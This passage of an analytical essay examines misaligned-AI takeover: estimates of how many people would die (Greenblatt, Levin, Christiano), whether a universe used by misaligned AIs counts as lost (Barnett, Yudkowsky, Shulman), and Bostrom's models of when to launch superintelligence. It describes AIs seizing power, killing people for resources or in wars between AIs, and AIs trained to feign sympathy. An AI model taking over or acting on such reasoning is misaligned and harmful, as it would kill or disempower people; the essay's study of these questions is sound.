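Greenblatt meant a share, which he thinks is a natural way to care, because even people who try to do the most good overall would mostly refuse to kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy, or to wipe out aliens for their planet. His critics replied that this describes humans, who have a poor sense of large quantities, and that training would not produce the same attitude in a superintelligence. One critic also questioned whether humans are so tolerant, arguing that many of us would want to use force to stop a civilisation from turning itself and its children into paperclips, even if its members wanted to.

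Neither side can cite an experiment on a mind of this kind. The kindness people show with small sums is some evidence for Christiano's view, since AIs learn from a vast amount of human writing, but an AI might learn to describe that kindness without acquiring it.

In chapter 13 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines an AI that does whatever is morally right, and supposes that the right act is always the one that produces the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering. The AI might then convert the accessible universe into "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Human brains are an inefficient way to produce pleasure, so we would probably all die. Bostrom suggests setting aside a small preserve for people, perhaps the Milky Way, and letting the AI have the other hundred billion galaxies. He says he would be inclined to prefer this, and that it is consistent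 with giving morality great weight, because the AI could still achieve nearly as much good "in fractional terms".

The number of galaxies is too high by his own count of stars, since 2 × 10^20 stars would fill only about two billion galaxies of a hundred billion stars each. The Milky Way would still be a small share of the total, and the AI would lose less by giving it up than by a year's delay at the highest rate.

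In *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2014) rejects the appeal to fractions because the choice affects only what happens inside the Milky Way. If 10^24 beings could thrive there under Bostrom's plan, and 10^45 even happier ones under the AI's, then by the moral theory in the example the preserve is an immense wrong, however much pleasure there is elsewhere. He compares Bostrom's reasoning to excusing a murder because seven billion other people are still alive. Häggström admits that he shares the preference for the preserve, but denies that it fits with taking that morality seriously.

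In Bostrom's example, people arrange the preserve before they hand over control, so it is no evidence that a misaligned AI would leave us one. The example does show how little malice or error it would take for an AI to kill people. This AI does exactly what it should under one theory of ethics, and people die unless somebody has given separate weight to their survival.

### Other buyers

An AI that didn't care about people might still keep them alive if someone else rewarded it for doing so. It might one day meet aliens who valued human survival and offered it resources in return. Greenblatt also considers acausal trade, in which two parties who can never communicate each do something for the other because each predicts that the other will do the same. For instance, a civilisation that had kept control of its AIs could run simulations of AIs that believed they had taken control, and reward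 the ones that treated their makers kindly. A real AI that couldn't rule out being in such a simulation would then have a reason to be kind.

If these trades work, a large and populated cosmos is good for people on Earth. Other civilisations might save us, even though they reduce the cosmic endowment by occupying part of it.

One participant in the discussion of the notes thought trade was less than 50 per cent likely to save people from something like death, because buyers could want different things. Some might pay for people living freely under their own star, others for a zoo, and others for perfect scans in storage, which an AI could sell to almost anyone. Greenblatt's optimism depends heavily on such buyers, whom nobody has ever detected. He thought there was about a 75 per cent chance that trade would make it worthwhile for an AI to use a ten-billionth of its resources to keep people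 alive, provided the AI cared about such trades and nobody paid more for something else. He gave only about a 35 per cent chance that an AI would care that much for its own reasons.

### How many people would die

Greenblatt defines a takeover as misaligned AIs seizing effectively all power, and estimates that about half of the people then alive would die, with a 25 per cent chance of human extinction. He builds these figures from three causes of death:

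| Cause | Chance of extinction | Wider toll |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large share of people die |
| A desire to kill people or do something equivalent to them | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself | 5%, if expansion hasn't already caused extinction | 25% of people on average, on the same condition |

The three together give, with some rounding, the 25 per cent chance of extinction. In the other 75 per cent of cases about 35 per cent of people die, which adds roughly another 25 per cent of the population to the expected toll. He counts people as dead if an AI scans their brains into a computer against their will and they would still object after thinking it over.

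The figure for industrial expansion comes from the argument about slight concern. Greenblatt gives an 85 per cent chance that the AIs have at least a small motive for keeping people alive, from their own preferences or from trade. He then allows a 20 per cent chance that a small motive isn't enough, so the chance that they have a motive and it is enough is about 70 per cent. The remaining adjustments, mainly for AIs that care much more, lower the chance of mass death from industrial expansion to about a quarter.

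An AI's motive to spare the Earth might be too weak if the AI is impatient. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, a month's delay reduces the value of everything the AI hopes to gain by about one part in 1,200, far more than a billionth. So an AI with no interest in distant galaxies could be more dangerous to people than one that plans for billions of years. Greenblatt notes that impatient AIs would also have less to gain from a long takeover and more reason to accept a deal.

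Competition between AIs has a similar effect. Christiano points out that a few days' delay hardly changes the total that AIs will ever own, but an AI that moves a few days before its rivals may get a much larger share. To win a war, it might also have to seize things that people need. He considers this the most likely way for humanity to die after a takeover. He thinks weak AIs are also more dangerous than a single all-powerful one that doesn't care about people, because weak AIs couldn't easily control people without killing them. Soares expects one AI to get so far ahead that any such conflict would be short.

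Greenblatt has revised these estimates several times. In the discussion of Soares's essay, he first gave a 50 per cent chance that a misaligned AI would kill more than 99 per cent of people, then about a third, and later 20 per cent. After the debate over his own notes, he became more pessimistic again and raised his estimate of the chance that most people die through industrial expansion to perhaps 35 per cent. He calls the notes "pretty low-effort" and the subject very speculative.

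In 2026, John Clark Levin argued that a takeover would probably kill almost everyone or almost no one. People who saw the oceans start to boil would fight back, and the AI would have to exterminate them or lose. Hospitals, power grids and armies keep deaths low until they fail, after which deaths rise steeply. He compares this with airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, though about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. He also thinks that calculations about galaxies assume too rational an AI, since present systems often defy people while in some confused or malicious state.

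Levin gives a 29 per cent chance of extinction or of a tiny remnant kept as if in a zoo, an 8 per cent chance that a superintelligence kills between 1 and 99 per cent of people, and a 63 per cent chance that it kills fewer than 1 per cent. Given a takeover, he expects about 89 per cent of people to die. That figure follows if a takeover happens only in the first two cases and half of humanity dies in the second, since (29 + 4)/37 is 0.89. If he calculated it this way, he excluded takeovers that kill hardly anyone, which Christiano's argument makes plausible. Levin's point about resistance is also weaker for an AI that already has all the power, because people could do little to resist it.

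### Deaths without a cosmos

If an AI could never leave the Earth, sparing people would mean letting them keep farmland, water and breathable air that made up a large part of everything it could ever use, so nobody could argue that it would lose little by sparing them.

If an AI could use only the Solar System's resources, whether it spared the Earth would depend on which of them were scarce. The Earth would still receive only one part in two billion of the Sun's light, and a month would be less than a ten-billionth of the time the Sun has left. But the Earth makes up about half the mass of the four rocky planets. An AI that wanted rock and metal would give up much of its supply by preserving the planet, but very little by keeping its inhabitants alive somewhere else.

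With the whole reachable universe available, the Earth's material becomes negligible too, and an AI that spared people would mainly lose the galaxies that the delay put out of reach. Cosmic resources are therefore the best reason to expect an AI that cares slightly about people to spare them, though they also give an indifferent AI an extra reason to hurry. The prediction that an indifferent AI would kill people doesn't depend on cosmic resources, since such an AI would take the Earth's resources for any gain at all. Deaths in a war between AIs, or in a takeover by an AI too weak to leave people alive, don't depend on them either.

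How much we value the stars doesn't affect any of these estimates, except perhaps through buyers who share our values, but it may affect how people talk about the estimates. Soares wrote that whether humanity ends up on a spare asteroid, in an alien zoo or nowhere "doesn't much matter" compared with securing the cosmic endowment. Shulman objected that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed. If someone who cares mainly about the endowment tells them that death is almost certain when it isn't, he is frightening them with a false claim, much like a climate activist who says that missing the next emissions target will soon kill everyone.

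Soares denied that he was misleading anyone. He does expect people to die, and he suspects that most people would care about more than their own families' survival if they thought about it longer. But Shulman is right that the prediction of deaths needs its own evidence. Greenblatt's and Levin's estimates differ by about three billion deaths, which matters to somebody who cares only about people now alive but hardly matters to somebody who counts every future life, since nearly all the stars are lost either way.

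## Whether a universe used by a misaligned AI counts as lost

An AI that expanded as Bostrom predicts would use nearly all the stars to build on a scale far beyond anything people have attempted, and some of what it built might have value. If an asteroid killed everyone on Earth instead, the stars would go unused unless another intelligent species arose.

Bostrom's claim that a misaligned AI would use the stars is in tension with his claim about loss, which counts all the good that the stars could have supported as gone. Both can be true only if the AI's use of the stars is worth much less than ours would have been, and the estimate of 10^58 lives doesn't establish that.

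### Barnett's argument

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics and ethics of AI, thinks people often take this premise for granted. Barnett argues in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* that an asteroid would leave the universe empty, while a misaligned AI would probably found a civilisation of its own. A total utilitarian adds up everyone's well-being, whatever their species. If the AIs are conscious, or have preferences that matter morally, their well-being counts as ours does. A takeover that killed every human would then be a disaster for the eight billion people alive at the time, but not necessarily an astronomical loss.

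In another essay, Barnett compares an AI takeover to one human generation replacing another. Everyone now alive will die anyway and leave the world to people who don't yet exist. He isn't sure that leaving it to AIs would be much worse, and he suspects that those who disagree care more about the human species as a category than about actual people or well-being. Critics answered that children share their parents' genes and much of their culture, so they usually value many of the same things.

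Barnett also offers a thought experiment. In one scenario, everybody alive gets a hundred years in utopia and then dies painlessly, and sentient aliens settle the world. In the other, everybody has two hellish years and a painful death, and new humans replace them. He expects most people to prefer the first, although humanity goes extinct in it. They probably would, but existing people are so much better off in the first scenario that we can learn little from the choice about how much anyone minds the extinction. A fairer test would give existing people the same hundred years in both scenarios.

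### How nearly equal the two futures must be

One reply to Barnett is that his conclusion holds only if the two futures are almost exactly equal in value. To make this precise, let an unused universe be worth 0 and the future that people would have made be worth 1, and let r be the value of the AI's future on the same scale. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, give such numbers a meaning by comparing gambles. On their approach, r = 0.3 means that the AI's future is exactly as good as a gamble with a 30 per cent chance of the human future and a 70 per cent chance of an unused universe. If the human future would have held 10^58 good lives, a takeover loses

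(1 − r) × 10^58 lives

apart from the deaths of people already alive. Those eight billion deaths are the larger harm only if

1 − r < 8 × 10^9 / 10^58 = 8 × 10^−49

so r would have to begin with 48 nines after the decimal point. The commenter who made the reply guessed that the two futures would have to match to within one part in 10^54. Bostrom's figure doesn't require quite so close a match, but the point stands. At r = 0.99, which sounds like a fine result, the loss is 10^56 lives.

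A smaller estimate of the future makes surprisingly little difference:

| Lives in the human future | How close r must be to 1 |
|---|---|
| 10^58 (Bostrom, digital minds) | within 8 × 10^−49 |
| 10^35 (Bostrom, people on planets) | within 8 × 10^−26 |
| 10^30 (Newberry's expected number) | within 8 × 10^−21 |
| 10^23 (a figure Barnett has used) | within 8 × 10^−14 |

This reply shows that the stakes are almost certainly astronomical, but not that a takeover would be bad. If r is greater than 1, the AI makes better use of the stars than we would have, so under the loss claim the takeover is an enormous gain. Barnett thinks we know so little about what AIs will want that we should suspend judgement on whether their civilisation would be better or worse than ours.

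Suppose r is equally likely to be 0 or 2. The expected value of r is 1 and the expected loss of future lives is zero, so the judgement depends on the eight billion deaths. But if the chance of 0 is higher than one half by just one part in a trillion, the expected loss is 2 × 10^46 lives. Anyone willing to put a number on the odds will find that the present deaths hardly count, unless the odds are almost perfectly balanced. Someone who suspends judgement, as Barnett recommends, may refuse to name any odds. They then can't use the loss claim to judge takeovers and have to rely on the deaths.

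One could also defend Barnett's conclusion by arguing that the human future might turn out much like the AI's. Values have changed in every generation, and people might eventually hand the universe over to AIs even if none ever seized it. Let h be the fraction of the possible value that people would have achieved, and a the fraction that the AI achieves. The loss is then (h − a) × 10^58 lives. If people would have achieved a tenth and the AI achieves a hundredth, the loss is 9 × 10^56 lives, which is less than a tenth of 10^58 but still vast. The loss is small only if h and a are nearly equal.

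### Adding up and comparing

The formula simply adds up lives. If value has a ceiling instead, the result can be completely different. Suppose a future with N good lives is worth

V = 1 − e^(−N / 10^20)

which can never exceed 1. A human future with 10^58 lives would be as close to the ceiling as makes no difference. So would an AI's future with as much well-being as 10^28 human lives, although by a simple count it would be only 10^−30 as good. An AI that wasted nearly everything could still leave a universe about as valuable as ours. But on this view, subtracting eight billion lives from either future also changes V by practically nothing, so anybody who holds it needs a separate reason to mind the deaths.

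The formula also requires a common scale for human lives and whatever the AI produces. Some people would reject such a scale because they want humanity to continue for its own sake, however happy its successors might be. Barnett calls this "human species preservationism" and rejects it as speciesist. The view is consistent, but it fits awkwardly with Bostrom's number. Most of his 10^58 people would be emulations, so anyone who counts them already accepts that software can live well, and must point to a difference in how AIs think, what they want or where they came from in order to count AIs for less.

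### Why the AI's future might be worth little

Yudkowsky (2009) argues in *Value is Fragile* that a future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless it is shaped by goals that inherit, in detail, both human morals and the standards by which we revise them. He doesn't object to a galaxy full of strange beings with pleasures he couldn't begin to understand. He thinks a good future would look like this, but that we won't get it by giving up control over the goals that shape it.

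Yudkowsky argues for this by removing one value at a time. A mind with almost every human value except our dislike of repetition might find a single excellent experience and replay it until the end of time. Another might want the feeling of making a discovery or helping a friend, but not care whether it had really done either. A third might make genuine discoveries without being conscious, so that nobody enjoyed them, though Yudkowsky doesn't know whether such a mind is possible. In each case one missing value ruins the future, but he doesn't claim that every omission would. Danaher's commentary for IEET quotes Yudkowsky's comparison with dialling nine of the ten digits of his phone number correctly, which doesn't connect you to somebody 90 per cent similar to him.

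Yudkowsky argues that endless repetition is pointless only by human standards, so a superintelligence would not necessarily avoid it. An agent needs to explore while it might find something better than what it has, but it gains nothing from exploring after that. Humans enjoy novelty beyond that point because of how we happened to evolve. A paperclip maximiser would also lack the human wish to welcome all kinds of minds.

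The argument is convincing about paperclips, but the other examples depend on which theory of well-being is true. A strict hedonist could consider the endlessly repeated experience an excellent use of cosmic resources, and r might then be well above 1. Moorhouse and MacAskill discuss a similar case, a future full of "happiness machines" that feel bliss but have no real autonomy or growth. This future may be close to the best possible if pleasure is all that matters, but it may have lost nearly all its potential value if knowledge, friendship and achievement also matter in themselves.

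Futures that people control are also fragile. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest treating the value of a future as the product of many factors, such as how it treats digital minds, how it divides up space and whether it allows enough variety. If there were ten factors and people scored 80 per cent on each, the product would be 0.8^10, or about 11 per cent, and a score of zero on any factor would make it zero. They think a single mistake could do great damage even in a rich, free and peaceful society, for instance if people owned conscious software and used it as they liked, or banned the most valuable goods as unnatural.

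Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, challenges Yudkowsky and Soares on this point. He suspects they regard changes in values among non-AI descendants as minor or unimportant. But if small changes in values destroy nearly all value, a few thousand years of ordinary human history might be enough to destroy it. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that an AI's values would be much further from ours than our great-grandchildren's will be. They think a machine could feel joy and marvel at the universe, but only if someone carefully built it to.

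In chapter 11 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines a society with technology far more intricate than anything on Earth today but without anyone who is conscious or whose welfare matters. It would have economic miracles "with nobody there to benefit", and he compares it to a Disneyland without children. He is discussing a world where many digital minds compete for work, but a single AI with no use for consciousness could produce the same result. For such a society r is 0, so the loss is the same as if the stars had gone unused.

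A little consciousness in such a society might not raise r much, because the amount of well-being also depends on whether anyone is trying to create good lives. In the discussion of Barnett's essay, one critic argued that computers designed to produce well-being would produce far more of it than computers that produced it as a by-product of other work. If an AI devoted a billionth of its computing to conscious workers with decent lives and the rest to proving theorems, r would be about 10^−9. The critic also thought that two civilisations that both aimed at good experiences could differ by a factor of a hundred in how much good they got from the same computer, because they disagreed about which experiences were best.

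The AI's goals may therefore matter more than whether it is conscious. An unconscious AI that cared about our values could fill the universe with people who enjoyed their lives, while a conscious AI that cared only about theorems might replace itself with an unconscious machine that proved them faster.

### Why it might be worth more

Barnett doubts that AIs will have the strange, simple goals of these examples. Companies train AIs on huge amounts of human writing, which is full of ideas about what is worth having, so he expects a misaligned AI's preferences to resemble human ones without matching them. Even an AI with an arbitrary goal might enjoy achieving it, just as a man might enjoy getting a luxury wristwatch. The man's desire for the watch doesn't seem to Barnett any nobler than an AI's desire for a paperclip.

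He also doubts that consciousness is rare. Many people think octopuses are conscious, although our last common ancestor with them was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If octopuses are conscious, consciousness has probably evolved at least twice, in very different brains. Most leading theories explain consciousness by how a mind handles information, not by what it is made of. On global workspace theory, for example, a mind is conscious of information that it makes available to many of its processes at once, and a sophisticated AI might well do that.

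If these theories are right, AIs are more likely to be conscious, but r depends on the probability. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the AIs are conscious and do as well as people would have, and a 10 per cent chance that they feel nothing. The expected value of r is then 0.9, and the expected loss is 10^57 lives. To offset that loss, Barnett would need some chance that the AIs' future is better than ours would have been.

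Barnett thinks a universe used by misaligned AIs could contain more well-being than one used by humans, because people aren't especially good at maximising well-being and few are total utilitarians. They breed billions of animals for meat and leave others to suffer in the wild because they like nature as it is. Barnett expects people with obedient AIs to spend most of their new wealth on themselves and their families. AIs that cared less about wilderness might build computers on protected land and run enormous numbers of happy minds there. A large population of modestly contented AIs could also have more total well-being than a few billion extremely rich humans.

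*Beyond Existential Risk* considers an argument that the very rich would behave differently. Suppose a person's satisfaction is

U = ln x + y / 10^6

where x is what he spends on himself and y is what he spends on moral aims. He cares very little about morality, but each further unit he spends on himself adds less than the one before. After a million units on himself, he does better to spend the rest on his moral aims. If he owns a trillion units, that is 99.9999 per cent of his wealth. As *Beyond Existential Risk* points out, this is no guarantee of a good future, because his moral aims could be mistaken, and some people have selfish desires that never run out, such as a wish to collect galaxies the way others collect stamps.

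Barnett's critic made a related point about prices. If people who mainly want status owned nine-tenths of the wealth, and people who want to create as much well-being as they can owned the rest, the status-seekers might compete for land on Earth or the prettiest stars. They might have little interest in computing power, so the others could buy most of it cheaply. This would help people with obedient AIs achieve more than Barnett expects, but the same reasoning would apply to an AI civilisation where AIs that cared about well-being owned a tenth of the wealth.

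Another participant used a toy model to argue that a human civilisation still has higher expected value. Suppose a million value systems can be expressed in human moral language, and only one is right. Humanity holds k of them, including the right one. A misaligned AI civilisation holds k drawn at random, and each civilisation divides its resources equally among the values it holds. Humanity therefore gives the right one 1/k of its resources. The AIs have only a k in a million chance of holding it, so in expectation r is k/10^6. With k = 1,000, r is one in a thousand.

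The model assumes that the other 999,999 value systems produce nothing worthwhile, which is the fragility assumption again, and that the AIs' values are drawn at random. Barnett would reject both assumptions. If training on human writing made AIs likely to pick up values humans already hold, r could be far higher.

Christiano doesn't find it reassuring that AIs come from us. In a passage that Barnett quotes, he says people imagine AIs as our children, making their own odd kind of art across the universe, but they could just as well be like our companies. He pictures an "automated PepsiCo" spreading from star to star and pursuing its own odd kind of profit. Barnett answers that its members might still be conscious and enjoy their work. Christiano has also warned that companies could train AIs to seem sympathetic and plead movingly for their rights, whatever the AIs wanted, so we couldn't judge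 r by asking them.

Christiano thinks that some AIs could be good successors without being aligned. He imagines simulating the Earth until evolution produces a civilisation slightly less mature than ours, and then handing control to it. We might trust its members if tests showed that they would do the same for others in our position. Somebody objected that we would trust them only because we expected them to share enough of our values, which makes them aligned in every way that matters. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who wrote a guest post for the research organisation Forethought, similarly wants people to hand most important decisions to AIs that think hard about moral arguments and change their minds. In both proposals people choose the successor carefully. An AI that seizes control has not been selected this way, so these cases show that r can be high but not that it is likely to be.

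### Worse than nothing

The AI's future could also be worth less than an empty universe, which would make r negative. Pain seems to have evolved because it is a simple way to make animals avoid harm, and a committee of the US National Research Council concluded in 2004 that we should regard all vertebrates as capable of it. Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor argue that a superintelligence might build worker robots or programs that could suffer, if that was the most efficient way to control them. This would be mind crime on a cosmic scale, and an AI indifferent to suffering would have no reason to look for a kinder method.

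An intelligent worker may not need pain, because it can understand that something will damage it without being hurt, but fear and stress might still be useful. Suppose 1 per cent of the AI's computers run minds whose lives are as bad as the human lives would have been good, and the rest produce nothing good or bad. Then r, the value the AI produces as a fraction of the value of those human lives, is −0.01. The loss is 1.01 × 10^58 lives, slightly more than the 10^58 lost if an asteroid had killed us. If all the computers ran such minds, r would be −1 and the loss would be twice the endowment.

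Even an AI that created no suffering could be worse than an asteroid. If other civilisations exist within our reach, or arise later, they could still use the stars after an asteroid hit the Earth, but an expanding AI would take those stars too. The formula leaves this out because it treats the universe without us as empty.

### Eudaimonians and Locusts

Carl Shulman argued in 2012 that competition does not make a low r inevitable. He rejected the argument that a civilisation that stopped to create good lives would fall behind one that used everything to expand, and that the second would own nearly all the stars after billions of years. He imagined two civilisations that start to expand at about the same time and close to each other. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead rich, happy lives. The Locusts want only to spread as fast as possible, and produce little or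 negative welfare.

The Eudaimonians can copy the Locusts' strategy by sending out self-replicating probes at close to the maximum speed and creating good lives only after the probes have reached the most distant galaxies they can. Each probe has to carry instructions for creating those lives, but it already needs an AI, star maps and a vast library of technology. Shulman guesses that the extra instructions might slow it by a trillionth. By the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind, which is much less than the usual distance between neighbouring stars and would matter less than chance differences in the routes.

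In an unlimited universe even this tiny handicap would eventually be decisive. After a trillion trillion light-years the Eudaimonians would be a trillion light-years behind, and the Locusts would have surrounded them. But the expansion of space stops both from spreading long before they get that far.

The Locusts might also burn up whole star systems to gain a little speed. Shulman thinks the Eudaimonians would match them as long as this gained more resources than it used, then stop when few unclaimed stars were left. Hanson commented that this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that it is easier to program patience into a probe than to find an equally patient human, and that error-correcting codes could prevent the probes' goals from mutating. His case is weaker if the Locusts can attack settled systems, because the Eudaimonians might have to keep using resources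 for defence. He replied that stars are far apart, and that the Eudaimonians could quickly use up their resources on good lives if they couldn't hold them for long.

If the two civilisations divided the universe evenly without wasting any of it, Shulman thought, the result could be half as good as if the Eudaimonians had it all. More generally, if people or others who create equally good lives get a share s of the stars and the rest is worth r per star by comparison, the whole is worth

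s + (1 − s) · r

If s is 0.5, this is 0.5 when r is 0 and 0.75 when r is 0.5. When r is −1, it is 0, because the misery in one half cancels the happiness in the other.

Shulman's argument means that an AI that cared about welfare wouldn't have to stop caring about it to expand, but it gives no reason to expect that a misaligned AI would care about welfare. Several AIs that took over together might have different goals and divide the stars between them. If a tenth of the stars went to AIs that filled them with lives as good as ours, and the other AIs produced nothing of value, the loss from the takeover would still be 9 × 10^57 lives.

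## What changes when only people alive today are counted

Bostrom first worked out what delaying space settlement would lose in his 2003 essay "Astronomical Waste". He argued that stars are radiating energy that will support nobody until people settle space. He considered only the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxy clusters that includes our galaxy and has about 10^13 stars. Using much the same method as he later used in *Superintelligence*, he estimated that a century's delay would lose 10^38 potential digital lives, or about 10^29 per second. If there were no digital minds and each star supported ten billion biological people, each second of delay would still lose more than ten trillion potential lives.

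Numbers like these seem to make speed more important than anything else, but Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion. Galaxies last for billions of years, and nobody could realistically change the date of settlement by more than a few decades. Delay therefore loses a tiny fraction of the total, while extinction loses all of it. Hence his estimate that a one-point cut in existential risk would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. If the stars stay usable for T years, a delay of d years loses about d/T of their value, and a one-point cut in risk saves 1 per cent of it. The two are equal when

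d = 0.01 × T

which is 10 million years if T is a billion.

This assumes that waiting is safe. Suppose some other disaster had a 0.1 per cent chance of wiping out humanity each year, and only superintelligence could remove that danger. Ten years of waiting would then cancel the benefit of a one-point cut in risk. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) models this trade-off between the risk of launching and the risks that accumulate beforehand. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Someone who counts all 10^58 lives should therefore accept a very long delay only if people can get through it safely.

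### The other verdict, in 2003 and 2014

"Astronomical Waste" also considers a utilitarian whose duties are mainly to people who exist or will exist anyway. If none of those people will live to see space settled, extinction would shorten the lives of the six billion people then alive by about 40 years each. Bostrom thought this would be a large disaster, but roughly comparable to poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing it would be very important but not the only thing that mattered.

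Cosmic resources could matter to people alive today if some of them might survive long enough to use them. Bostrom thought it would be overconfident to put the chance of this below about 1 per cent. He admitted that extra wealth does little for people who are already comfortable, and that Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically better off than many people with far less money. But future technology might turn resources into greater mental powers and vastly longer lives, and more of either might always be worth having. Existing people would lose this chance if humanity went extinct, or if they died of old age before the technology arrived. Anyone who cares only about existing people has to balance these two risks, which makes faster development more attractive.

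Bostrom repeats the point in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*. He writes that, by default, almost everyone now alive will be dead within a century. From a person-affecting perspective, this is a strong reason to hurry technologies that extend life, because they would let more of us reach the intelligence explosion. It is also a reason to welcome faster computer hardware and faster progress towards brain emulation, even where these would be too dangerous from an impersonal perspective. He thinks any increase in existential risk would probably matter less to existing people than a better chance of living to see superintelligence.

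### Surgery or Russian roulette

In his latest treatment, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom counts only people alive today and calculates how long they should wait for superintelligence at probabilities of catastrophe from 1 to 99 per cent. He does not retract his prediction about what a misaligned AI would do.

Bostrom compares AI development to risky surgery for a fatal heart condition. The patient might die on the operating table, but he will certainly die without the operation. Critics of AI development sometimes compare it instead to Russian roulette, which people can survive by refusing to play. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks an aligned superintelligence could develop cures for disease and reverse ageing.

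His simplest model compares launching a superintelligence immediately with never launching one. Without it, people have an average of 40 years left. With it, they keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for the rest of their lives, about 0.07 per cent a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

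(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

so x can be as high as 97 per cent. The limit depends heavily on how much longer people would live and on how much better their lives would be, as the figures in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* make clear:

| Life expectancy after a successful launch | Life no better than now | Life twice as good | Life ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
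| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

Discounting lowers the first of these limits a great deal, because a person who cares less about the distant future gives up less by refusing the operation. At 3 per cent a year, 1,400 years of life expectancy is worth about 33 years today, and 40 years is worth about 18. If life after the launch is no better than now, the highest acceptable risk falls to 1 − 18.2/32.6, or 44 per cent.

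The 97 per cent limit also treats all life-years as interchangeable. Bostrom mentions in a note that x could instead stand for the expected share of people who die. One critic pointed out that the same calculation would then favour killing 97 per cent of humanity so that the other 3 per cent could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom replied that he had claimed only that launching would raise average life expectancy, not that such a risk was acceptable. He said he had added other models because this one ignores how people share the benefits and whether they value their thousandth year as much as their fiftieth.

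### How long to wait

A patient might do better to wait for a more skilful surgeon. In Bostrom's timing model, safety research cuts the risk of catastrophe by a constant fraction every year, while people go on dying at a constant rate. Let p be the risk today, r the continuous rate at which research reduces it, m₀ the annual death rate before the launch (1/40) and m₁ the rate afterwards (1/1,400). Life expectancy is highest if the launch takes place after

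t* = (1/r) · ln[ p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

years, or immediately if this is negative. Some of the results, without discounting, are:

| Yearly cut in risk | 5% risk today | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
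| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

The longest waits come only when the risk starts high and research moves at a moderate pace. Very slow research gives people little reason to wait because the risk hardly falls, while very fast research soon makes further waiting unnecessary.

Bostrom then adds complications one at a time. A 3 per cent discount rate lengthens most of the waits. If people would enjoy life twice as much after the launch, the waits get shorter again, and if the improvement is large enough, impatience becomes a reason to hurry. He also allows for people who would refuse a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying on the spot. He represents them with the utility function

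u(x) = x^(1−γ) / (1 − γ)

where x is the discounted, quality-adjusted length of a life and γ is 0.26, a value he derives from research on health choices. Each extra year then adds less than the one before. With this function, a 3 per cent discount rate and life twice as good afterwards, people who face a 50 per cent risk that falls by 10 per cent a year should wait 8.4 years instead of 6.7. They would still launch with a 20.6 per cent chance that everybody dies.

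But safety research may not progress at a constant rate. Bostrom expects it to speed up when researchers can examine the actual system and use it in their work, and to slow down once they have solved the easier problems. In one scenario, the system is five years away and research cuts the risk by 5 per cent a year until then. Once the system exists, research cuts the risk at an annual rate of 70 per cent for 0.3 years, then 25 per cent for a year, and much more slowly after that. If the risk today is 20 per cent, the best pause after building the system is about nine months.

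If people alive today could also build superintelligence sooner, they would do better in this model to have it immediately and pause for 1.3 years before launching it. Bostrom sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". At the model's rates, the launch would come about four and a half years earlier, with a 10.5 per cent chance of catastrophe instead of 9.4. On the impersonal view, this is a terrible trade, because it accepts an extra percentage point of risk to save less than five years.

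He also lets people test the system before deciding whether to launch it. They don't know which of seven levels, from 1 to 99 per cent, its risk starts at, and they run a test each time research has cut the risk by another fifth. A system with a 30 per cent chance of causing catastrophe fails a test 30 per cent of the time. In one scenario, testing delays the average launch from 1.5 to about 3 years after the system exists and cuts the risk from 15.1 to 11.5 per cent. In another, people launch two years earlier on average because good results reassure them. Testing helps only if those in charge are willing to change their plans when a system fails.

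### What one percentage point would justify

The following example is this reference's own arithmetic. It asks how long a delay would be worth accepting to cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point, counting only present lives. Of the eight billion people now alive, the cut saves 80 million in expectation. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year. If a beneficial superintelligence would have prevented all those deaths, the longest worthwhile delay is

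80 million ÷ 62 million per year ≈ 1.3 years

or between 15 and 16 months. In "Astronomical Waste", the same cut justified more than 10 million years, nearly eight million times as long. The AI is equally dangerous in both calculations. The only thing that has changed is whether the people who would fill the stars count.

Three other assumptions would each lengthen the acceptable delay a little, but none would bring it near 10 million years. If superintelligence could prevent only half of all deaths, the acceptable delay would be 2.6 years. If there were still a 20 per cent chance that the launch would kill everyone, a year's delay would lose only 80 per cent as much as it would without that risk, and the acceptable delay would be 1.6 years. If superintelligence gave each person it saved only ten more years, while extinction took an average of 40 years from each person, the acceptable delay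 would be about five years.

Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, reaches similar conclusions without a formal model. He would accept a year's delay to reduce the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a decade's delay to reduce it by one. The arithmetic supports him on both. A ten-point reduction saves an expected 800 million people alive today, compared with the 62 million who die in a year. A one-point reduction saves an expected 80 million, compared with the roughly 620 million who die in a decade. (Barnett's figure of nearly a billion deaths in a decade is too high at the present rate.) He also thinks AI is very unlikely to cause extinction and that a pause would hardly reduce the risk, because people made aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthetics safer by using them and correcting their faults. That method works only when people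 can survive the accidents, and they could not if Bostrom is right about a misaligned superintelligence.

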